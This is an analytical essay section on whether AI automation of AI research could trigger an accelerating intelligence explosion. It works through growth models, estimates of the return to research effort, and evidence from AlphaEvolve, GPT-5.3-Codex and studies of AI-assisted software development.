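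AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, a basic operation in Gemini. The kernel for that operation became 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%.

This does meet the first half of the test, since Gemini powers AlphaEvolve. More efficient training lets Google make a slightly better Gemini with the same chips, which should make AlphaEvolve slightly better too. But the effect is small. At the pace Cunningham and colleagues report, the field's algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% roughly every four days. The saving in staff time may matter more. Google DeepMind says work on a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

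AlphaEvolve also works on other parts of the loop. Its scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and it removed unnecessary parts of a circuit in Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool in designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system also found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, though Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Google's.

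### How much room existing code has left

Tuning can at most double the speed of a kernel that already runs at half of its chip's limit, and most of that gain comes early. Suppose each round closes half of the remaining gap to that limit. The first round takes the kernel from 50% of the limit to 75%, multiplying its speed by 1.5. The next two rounds multiply its speed by 1.17 and 1.07. A more skilled agent might finish all three rounds in an afternoon, but it would face the same limit.

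The whole training run gains even less than the kernel. If a kernel takes a share s of the run and works at a fraction u of its limit, tuning can't reduce the time below

1 − s + s × u

of what it was. With s at 80% and u at 50%, the run still needs 60% of its original time, so it becomes at most 1.67 times as fast.

Published speed-ups differ so much because some starting code leaves far more room for improvement than other code. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped it up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This is good evidence that the models have become much better at this kind of work. But a 52-fold gain is only possible if the original code ran at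 less than 2% of the best achievable speed, and code on which a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars is unlikely to be that inefficient. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training.

New methods can get around the limit set by a chip's top speed because they reduce the work to be done, while tuning only makes the chip do the same work faster. Multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the method taught in school. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, or 23% fewer, though the reduction in total work is smaller in practice because the method needs more additions. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for grids of complex numbers.

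This example supports both sides. Strassen's method saved work that no amount of tuning could have saved, but the next improvement for such grids came 56 years later and saved only another 2%. AI research as a whole has made much larger gains, and the limit on tuning has not held it back. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold. Tuning alone could have achieved this only if the original code had used less than 0.15% of what the chips could do, so most of the gain must have come from better methods and data.

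Nobody knows how many such methods remain, or how much faster AI could find them. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (early 2026), the policy writer Dean Ball starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that a company's efficiency improves about fourfold a year. If automation gave the company ten times as many researchers, the yearly gain might grow tenfold, though Ball thinks this unlikely. It might instead double, or rise by only a fifth if human researchers had already been finding most of the practical improvements. At worst, AI would find only the gains that people would have found anyway, but sooner. Progress would still speed up for a while, but the available ideas would also run out sooner.

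### Helping to build the successor

When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the company's researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run and to compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier models. Engineers used Codex to adapt the harness in which the model would run. After its release, the model also adjusted the number of chips in use as customer traffic rose and fell.

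The word "itself" is therefore imprecise. Early versions helped people train and run later versions, and no model rewrote its own weights. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines such as "Codex built itself" an overstatement and pointed out that some other software firms already used AI for similar jobs. That is fair, but those firms were not making the next coding model. At OpenAI, the same debugging helps produce a model that is better at debugging.

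OpenAI has not estimated how much slower or worse the project would have been without the model's help. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, compared with 64.0% for its predecessor. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, it scored 56.8%, compared with 56.4%. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the staff. GPT-5.3-Codex counts as recursive self-improvement in Forethought's sense, but not in Anthropic's. Whether it counts in Yudkowsky's sense depends on how much easier it made the next improvement, which OpenAI did not measure.

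How widely the second premise applies depends on how much of AI research is programming. Ball argues that much of it is, because researchers mostly write code and run experiments to find many small gains in efficiency. Anthropic similarly argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly enlarge something, see what breaks and fix it. But in June 2026 Anthropic still found Claude well behind skilled people at choosing which goals to pursue. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become extremely good at certain kinds of optimization without becoming equally good at the other kinds of improvement that research needs.

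The premise requires only that programming skill improve some of the software companies use to make AI, and AlphaEvolve and GPT-5.3-Codex are enough to show this. The same skill may not be enough to build AI that designs its own successor. If a company did build such a system, how long the gains lasted would depend on how quickly new methods became harder to find.

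## The threshold if AI does all the research

In 1995 the American economist Charles Jones built a model of economic growth in which each new idea takes more effort to find than the last. The model can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Economists now use it to make the third premise of the threshold argument precise for the case of full automation.

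### From Jones's equation to r

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. In Jones's model, the monthly improvement in A is proportional to

L^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many workers. If it were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. Economists usually set it lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. At 0.6, twice as many researchers make 52% more progress.

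The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see if we divide by A, which turns the monthly improvement into a growth rate proportional to

L^λ × A^(−β).

If β is 0.4 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 24%. To keep the growth rate steady, the company has to multiply its staff by 2^(β/λ) every time efficiency doubles. If λ is 0.6, that means 59% more researchers each time.

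A fully automated company gets its researchers in a different way. If its stock of chips is fixed and efficiency doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^(λ−β).

To keep pace, the company needs its workforce to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) per doubling, and the workforce grows by a factor of 2. The ratio λ/β is the return to research effort, r. If r is above 1, the company has more researchers than it needs to keep pace, so progress accelerates. Progress holds steady if r is 1 and slows if r is below 1.

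We can also describe r without mentioning automation, as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is about 1.7 in the earlier example where each doubling took one and a half times as much work as the last, and 0.63 in the one where each took three times as much. (In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β instead. That quantity passes 1 at the same point but otherwise has different values.)

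The step from efficiency to labour is the weakest part of the derivation. It is sound if A measures how efficiently a company can run a finished model, because using less compute per copy lets the company run more copies. But algorithmic efficiency usually refers to training, and more efficient training gives a company a better model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues get the same equation for training only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

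### Two worked cases

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months, and λ is 0.6. The table shows what happens for three values of β.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Months until efficiency is 8 times higher | 16 | 18 | 21 |
| Months until it is about 1,000 times higher | 35 | 60 | 121 |

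When r is 1.5, the total time for any number of doublings is the first doubling time multiplied by

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + 0.87³ + …

This sum never exceeds about 7.7, however many terms we add. In the model, efficiency therefore becomes infinite after 7.7 times the first doubling time, or just under four years. When r is 0.75, each term is larger than the last, so efficiency keeps rising forever but by a smaller percentage each year.

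The three cases look alike at first. After three doublings, the accelerating company is only five months ahead of the fading one, and ordinary luck in research could produce a gap of that size. A company might therefore not know which case it was in until it had made much more progress.

How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference λ − β, not on r alone. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, and the model takes almost twice as long to reach infinity.

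Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. Ignoring duplicated effort, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last. Efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in a little under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to recent yearly progress from software and hardware together. So even below the threshold, a company whose AI can already do all of its research could keep producing much better AI for about a year without new chips.

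### Why the acceleration would end

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real process to reach infinity. The usual view is that the model would describe part of the growth and then stop fitting. There must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and as a company approaches it, r has to fall below 1 and eventually to zero. The limit might be how good a neural network can get, or it might come from training data that lacks some kinds of information. A company that got past one of these limits by inventing a different kind of AI would reach another.

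Eth and Davidson see no good reason to place the limit just above the first AI that can do all the research. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. The first such AI will also probably need far more compute for training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

The time each improvement takes is another limit. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI company improves its models in steps. Ord shows that, however large the steps are, the process can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time per step shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described such a process in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers that double in speed, each doubling lets them achieve the next in half the time. If the first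 takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so the infinite series ends after four years. But a company has to train each model, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the training time arbitrarily close to zero.

We can add such a limit to the case where r is 1.5 by assuming that each new model doubles efficiency and that no company can make one in less than a month. Doubling times then shrink from six months to one over about three years, while efficiency rises nearly 8,000-fold. After that, the growth rate stops rising, but efficiency still doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year, until some other limit stops it. The third premise would therefore hold for about three years, which is long enough for most of the consequences that people hope for or fear.

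Jones's equation also sets no limit on how much research a company can do at once. In the model, a company with enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time to finish. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a parameter for these constraints, so knowing that r is above 1 would no longer be enough to determine how the loop behaves.

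### Estimates of r

No company has automated all of its research, so economists estimate r by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Eth and Davidson give a rough example for computer algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year over several decades, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though they advise readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate.

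Researchers at Epoch AI have made more careful estimates. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published an early set in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by counting published papers. Chan and colleagues rely on these results. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated a similar quantity from how fast models become more efficient at a fixed set of tasks.

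| Source | Subject | Central r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with growing compute | | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with fixed compute | | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

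Eth and Davidson's ranges are judgements, not statistical intervals. They started from the image recognition estimate and raised it by perhaps a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. They then lowered it because a company with a fixed supply of chips can run fewer experiments.

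Language models matter most here, and they have the highest central estimate of Ho and Whitfill's three fields. The 90% interval for that estimate, from 1.07 to 3.21, is above 1. If the data and the model were sound, this would be fairly strong evidence for the third premise under full automation.

Ho and Whitfill doubt their data on both research effort and efficiency. Counting only papers on language models leaves out useful work from neighbouring fields. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which draw heavily on computer vision research. If effort in those fields grew more slowly, the true r is higher than the estimate. For efficiency, they had only an average growth rate for software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

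They also measured effort by OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models in general roughly tripled. If we weight compute at two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, r is about 0.96. This estimate is just below the threshold and leaves out contributions from researchers at other institutions.

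Growing compute creates a further problem. Past researchers had more chips each year, and some of their discoveries help only at large scale. Chan and colleagues point out that the Transformer brings large gains in big training runs and rather small ones in little runs. Some of what looks like a return to research effort may therefore be a return to chips, in which case r would be lower at a company with a fixed supply. Under one common assumption about how research uses chips, Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall by a factor of three, which puts them all below 1. (See "Whether compute, data or time would stop the loop".)

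Tadepalli finds that existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. If only the researchers' labour matters, r seems somewhat more likely than not to be above 1, but the estimates are too uncertain to rely on, and adjusting for compute would reverse the conclusion.

### How fast and how far an explosion would go

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if r stayed at the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. They start from the present pace, with efficiency doubling about every four and a half months. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

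This result depends on an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Jones's model normally rules that out. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years instead of a year and a half. A λ of 1.40 also implies that 900 times as many researchers would make progress more than 13,000 times as fast, which is absurd. The year-and-a-half figure is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

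Their calculation also leaves out the jump when AI first replaces human researchers. That jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than today's models.

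Davidson and Houlden (2025) include the jump in their simulations. They suppose that AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They guess, partly from surveys of AI researchers, that software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and keep compute fixed.

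They also set a ceiling on how efficient the software can become. They estimate that the first AI able to do all the research would need between 100 and a million times as much training compute as a person's brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They think human learning is itself 10^4 to 10^10 times less efficient than the limit. Together, these estimates leave room for a gain of 10^6 to 10^16, far more than anyone has observed. In the simulations, r falls by the same amount each time efficiency doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. At their median values, r drops below 1 after about six doublings, so the acceleration ends when efficiency has risen about 70-fold.

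They estimate about a 60% chance that three or more years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that ten or more years would. For the same progress within four months, their estimates are about 40% and 10%. They do not expect progress over a year to be 30 times as fast as now unless someone finds a fundamentally different way to make AI. They warn against putting much trust in the exact numbers.

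The one-year figures support the third premise less than they seem to. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so making three years of total progress in one year from software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as before. They assume that the initial jump multiplies the speed of software progress by between 2 and 32, with each doubling in that range equally likely, so the jump alone has a 60% chance of exceeding six. Ten years of progress requires software to improve 20 times as fast, and the jump alone has a 17% chance of achieving that. The results would be nearly the same if progress never accelerated after the jump, because the simulations in which it speeds up roughly offset those in which it fades.

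Acceleration matters more over four months. Making three years of progress in that time requires software to improve 18 times as fast. The jump alone would achieve this in only 21% of cases, about half the reported probability. A company could therefore see a year of very fast progress without a self-sustaining loop, but the most extreme outcomes mostly require one.

### Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky

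The economists' models are mostly about a growing number of AI researchers, while the philosophical arguments are about increasingly intelligent ones. Ho and Whitfill think most people who speak of an explosion mean one in intelligence, and say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably change little. Greater intelligence might matter more than greater numbers, which would raise r. But if we measured research by the intelligence it adds, recent progress might look slower, which would lower r.

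I. J. Good argued that each machine could design a better one, but he did not establish how much better it would be or how long it would take to build.

David Chalmers (2010) stated the missing step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence has no upper limit. But if every generation takes equally long, intelligence grows exponentially at a constant rate. For the growth rate to keep rising, as the third premise requires, later machines must also work faster or make larger percentage improvements.

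Chalmers recognised that the thesis could fail. A gain of 10% might lead to a gain of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case intelligence would never rise by more than about 21% in total. An r below 1 is a much milder failure, because it slows progress but does not stop it. Both outcomes count as "diminishing returns", so showing that returns diminish is not enough to show that progress would end.

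*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes, on average, fewer than one further fission. When Enrico Fermi's team raised this average to 1.0006 in the first reactor in 1942, the reaction doubled in strength about every two minutes. The comparison illustrates well how a tiny change near a threshold can have a large effect.

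It is less clear what corresponds to a fission. If each improvement adds a fixed amount to an AI system's ability and leads to slightly more than one further improvement, ability grows exponentially at a steady rate. If each improvement instead adds a fixed percentage, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Only the second version supports the third premise. Jones's model makes this choice explicit, but it measures efficiency, not intelligence.

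Yudkowsky also appeals to human evolution. Brains take a lot of energy to grow and maintain, yet those of our ancestors kept getting larger over millions of years. He takes this as evidence that the returns to better brains did not fall off steeply. It is some evidence that there was no barrier just below the human level. But brains were selected for their effect on survival and reproduction, not for their ability to design better brains, so we can learn little about r from their evolution.

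### Hanson and Thorstad

The economist Robin Hanson debated these ideas with Yudkowsky in 2008. He argued that intelligence depends less on a few deep insights than on many small tools and pieces of knowledge, which people all over the world discover and trade. On this view, a single project that improves itself would have trouble outrunning everyone else. Hanson did expect machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but he objected mainly to the idea of an intelligence explosion inside one project.

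The residual connections in the Transformer fit his picture, since language researchers took them from another field. If most of a company's useful ideas come from outside, automating its own staff speeds up only part of the process. But a company that can run the equivalent of millions of researchers would depend less on outside ideas, because it could explore many neighbouring fields itself. Yudkowsky replied that humans left other apes far behind after comparatively small changes to the brain. His example shows that small differences in design can have large effects, but those changes did not come from people redesigning their own brains.

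David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) attacks the growth assumptions more directly. It rejects the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him among critics who find that arguments for a singularity rest on undersupported premises about accelerating growth.

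One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, and computer chips are a standard example. According to a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, by 2014 it took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of components on a chip every two years. But 18-fold growth is only about four doublings of the workforce, and the number of components doubled more than 20 times over the same period, so r was about 5. Eth and Davidson similarly report values of about 5 to 7 for computing hardware, measured by research spending. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find while r stays far above 1. Faster chips did not add to the research workforce, so chip progress did not become explosive. With full automation, better AI software would add to the workforce that improves it.

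Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in their Elo ratings, the standard scores for chess players. Ord replies that Elo is a logarithmic scale, and that the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. He finds nothing in the data that shows which scale is right. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also complicates his opponents' case, because progress can accelerate on one scale and not on another. Anyone who claims that AI progress keeps getting faster therefore has to specify a measure, such as algorithmic efficiency, and gains on that measure may not bring equal gains in what AI can do.

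Thorstad also holds that such an extraordinary claim needs equally strong evidence. The estimates of r don't meet that standard, because most of their ranges extend both above and below 1. But they make an explosion plausible enough that we can't dismiss it as speculation. The third premise also claims less than the hypothesis Thorstad rejects, because it requires progress to accelerate but not to reach any particular level of intelligence.

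Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer with r, because the derivation of r assumes that AI does every research task and so excludes any step that only people can do. A company that had automated most of its research but not all of it would still need people for those steps.

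## The threshold while people still do part of the work

Suppose that programming takes up 40% of the time in a research project, and that a coding agent makes it ten times faster. The programming then takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%. The project finishes in 64% of the time, so research is 1.56 times as fast. Even an agent that programmed instantly would make it only 1.67 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share s of the work k times faster, the whole project runs

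1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed of research if AI is 10 times faster | Speed if AI takes no time at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

When AI does 40% of the work, the agent's speed hardly matters, and a company gains much more by extending AI to other kinds of work. The agent's speed matters a great deal when AI does 99%. Every figure in the table is a constant speed-up, so progress keeps accelerating only if AI's share of the work or the agent's speed keeps rising fast enough.

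The formula assumes that research always needs the same mix of work, but researchers can change the mix when one part becomes cheap. Instead of spending a week deciding which of ten designs to try, they might ask an agent to program all ten. Economists measure this freedom by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At zero the mix is fixed, and at higher values more of the cheap work can stand in for the expensive work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes the effect of AI on any field of research depend on the same three things: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. (He is not the Charles Jones whose growth model appeared in the previous section.)

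### What happened in ordinary software work

The best evidence on how strong the bottlenecks are comes from ordinary programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated that the first generation of AI tools, autocomplete, raised the number of saved changes to code by 40%. Adding the second, agents that work in conversation with a programmer, brought the increase to 140%, and adding the third, agents that work alone, brought it to 180%.

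The output of finished software rose much less. Quartz (2026) reports that with the latest tools developers produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases, though a later summary from MIT's Sloan School of Management puts the increase in releases at 30%. Line counts probably exaggerate the gap, since a model can easily write more code than a job needs, but the gap between saved changes and releases is still large. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, 0.25. If that elasticity also held for AI research, and programming were still 40% of the work, instant programming would make research about 2 times as fast instead of 1.67 times.

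They also looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. That finding has less bearing on AI research, because people have limited time for apps, whereas an AI company benefits from a better training program even if it has no customers for it.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed the 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for approval before it joins the main code. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use, so the researchers treat its results as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

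It reached the target, but only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, doubling after roughly nine months. Old code limited the gains, which were concentrated in projects started since 2022 and barely present in older ones. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to check as before. Within months, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Human review was a bottleneck at this company for a while, and then the company handed much of it to AI as well. Engineers did not have to reverse or repair changes more often than before, but the researchers did not measure finished products, and some damage from careless review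 would take longer to appear.

The researchers also didn't assign the tools at random, so they can't say exactly how much of the increase AI caused. A randomised trial would give a firmer figure, but such trials are becoming hard to run. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that more developers were declining to join its trial because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too low. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

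### More kinds of task, and more from each chip

Tadepalli builds a model around the two directions of improvement in the table above. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. "Efficiency" is how much work each chip does on those tasks, counting the quality of the work, so an agent that writes better code with the same compute is more efficient. In the model, the company has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips for running its AI researchers.

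Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and chips that can do the work of 10,000 more, but only on 90% of the tasks. If the mix of tasks is fixed, all 100 people work on the remaining 10%, and the company does as much research as 1,000 people could do alone. Making the chips' software a hundred times more efficient would change nothing, because people would still take just as long to do their 10%. If AI instead learned to do 99.9% of the tasks with no gain in efficiency, the 100 people could do their share of the work for as much research as 100,000 people could do alone. But the company would be limited to the work of 10,100 researchers, because that is its total of human and artificial labor.

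Each improvement is therefore wasted, after a point, without the other. To turn this into conditions, Tadepalli uses the λ and β of Charles Jones's model (how well research divides among many workers, and how quickly ideas get harder to find). Suppose a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). Progress then ends in a self-sustaining acceleration only if both

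λη / β > 1 and λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1.

The first expression is the return to research effort from the previous section, measured by how cheaply a company can run its AI. The second is a return on capability. Even with unlimited AI labour, the share of tasks left to people would set a ceiling on research, and the return on capability is the number of times this ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For this return to reach 1 when the mix of tasks is fixed, people's share has to fall by at least half with each doubling of effort. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, a fall of about 24% is enough, because plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run, and how strongly.

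In this model, people's share of research tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and an explosion is still possible. So the third premise of the threshold argument requires only that automation keep spreading fast enough, not that it become complete.

To estimate how fast automation spreads, Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with the distribution of task lengths and finds that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Some of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, so Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth to software. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

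The return on efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, as shown in the previous section's table, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. In 49% of the draws, both returns were above 1 and the model produced an explosion. In 37% only efficiency fell short, in 7% only capability did, and in the remaining 7% both did. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for some very poor data.

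The outcome depended heavily on efficiency. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws. No explosions occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency, while 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth produced one. Knowing that growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

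Estimates of it disagree widely. One study infers growth of 3.2-fold a year from the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on hard science questions, which would put the return at about 1.4. In a separate study, some of the same researchers retrained older network designs and found that nearly all the gains since 2012 depended on the scale of training. The gains that didn't depend on scale came to only 2.6-fold over eleven years, which would put the return at 0.1. Tadepalli averages four such estimates, giving half the weight to the one from prices, so the central figure of 1.07 combines estimates that strongly support opposite conclusions.

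The capability figure is less reliable than its larger margin above 1 suggests. Tadepalli fitted the distribution of long tasks to 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. A cut-off of one hour instead of four would lower the return from 3.45 to about 1.4.

Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. The model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But a senior researcher may need only an hour to decide that a project is hopeless, and that decision may be harder to automate than a week of programming. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and agents do best under those conditions. If research contains many short tasks without these features, AI will take over research tasks more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

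### How strong the loop is now

Tadepalli's conditions are about where present trends would eventually lead. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop sustains itself today. They multiply the elasticities of three links:

- how much algorithmic efficiency rises, in the long run, with research effort;
- how much effective research effort rises with the ability of AI;
- how much the ability of AI rises with algorithmic efficiency.

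The loop is self-sustaining if the product is above 1. The measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

They put the first link at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. For the third link they compare the scores of models with the compute used in training them. Multiplying training compute by 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms) adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that multiplying efficiency by 2.72 does the same. Nobody has measured the second link, so they leave it as an unknown, ε (epsilon), the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition is then

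1 × ε × 6.5 > 1,

so ε has to be more than about 0.15. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from the one to the other had made its research about 15% more productive.

They look at a longer period to see whether that is likely. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside the first version of Claude Code in February 2025. It was unclear then whether AI made engineers any faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Research would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

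When efficiency rises 2.72-fold, research effort also has to rise 2.72-fold to keep the growth rate steady. On these figures, better AI supplies only a 1.76-fold increase, so the company has to provide the rest by hiring people and buying chips.

The gap between 9% and 15% doesn't deserve much weight. Two of the paper's authors, in a note published by METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The fourfold gain is self-reported by staff and, according to the paper, very likely too high. The survey also accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may be the wrong number to divide by. Research also needs chips, so a fourfold gain in what staff get done produces a smaller gain in research. If staff time accounts for a third of research, as in the hypothetical firm of an earlier section, quadrupling it yields 59% more research, or about 3% per point.

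Other weaknesses in the estimate could push the result over the threshold. The 9% is an average, and the effect of each point has probably grown as models improved. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the effect would be 17% a point. The first link is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when we count every stage of development. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop would already be self-sustaining. I think the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself in 2025 and early 2026, but the shortfall is too small for the data to confirm.

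The paper contains another way to estimate the second link, which also suggests that the loop is still weak. One more ECI point seems to be worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same model. If a company spends its money efficiently, the effect on its research is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For one point to have a 15% effect, that share would have to be half if the point is worth 30% more copies, and all of the spending if it is worth 15% more.

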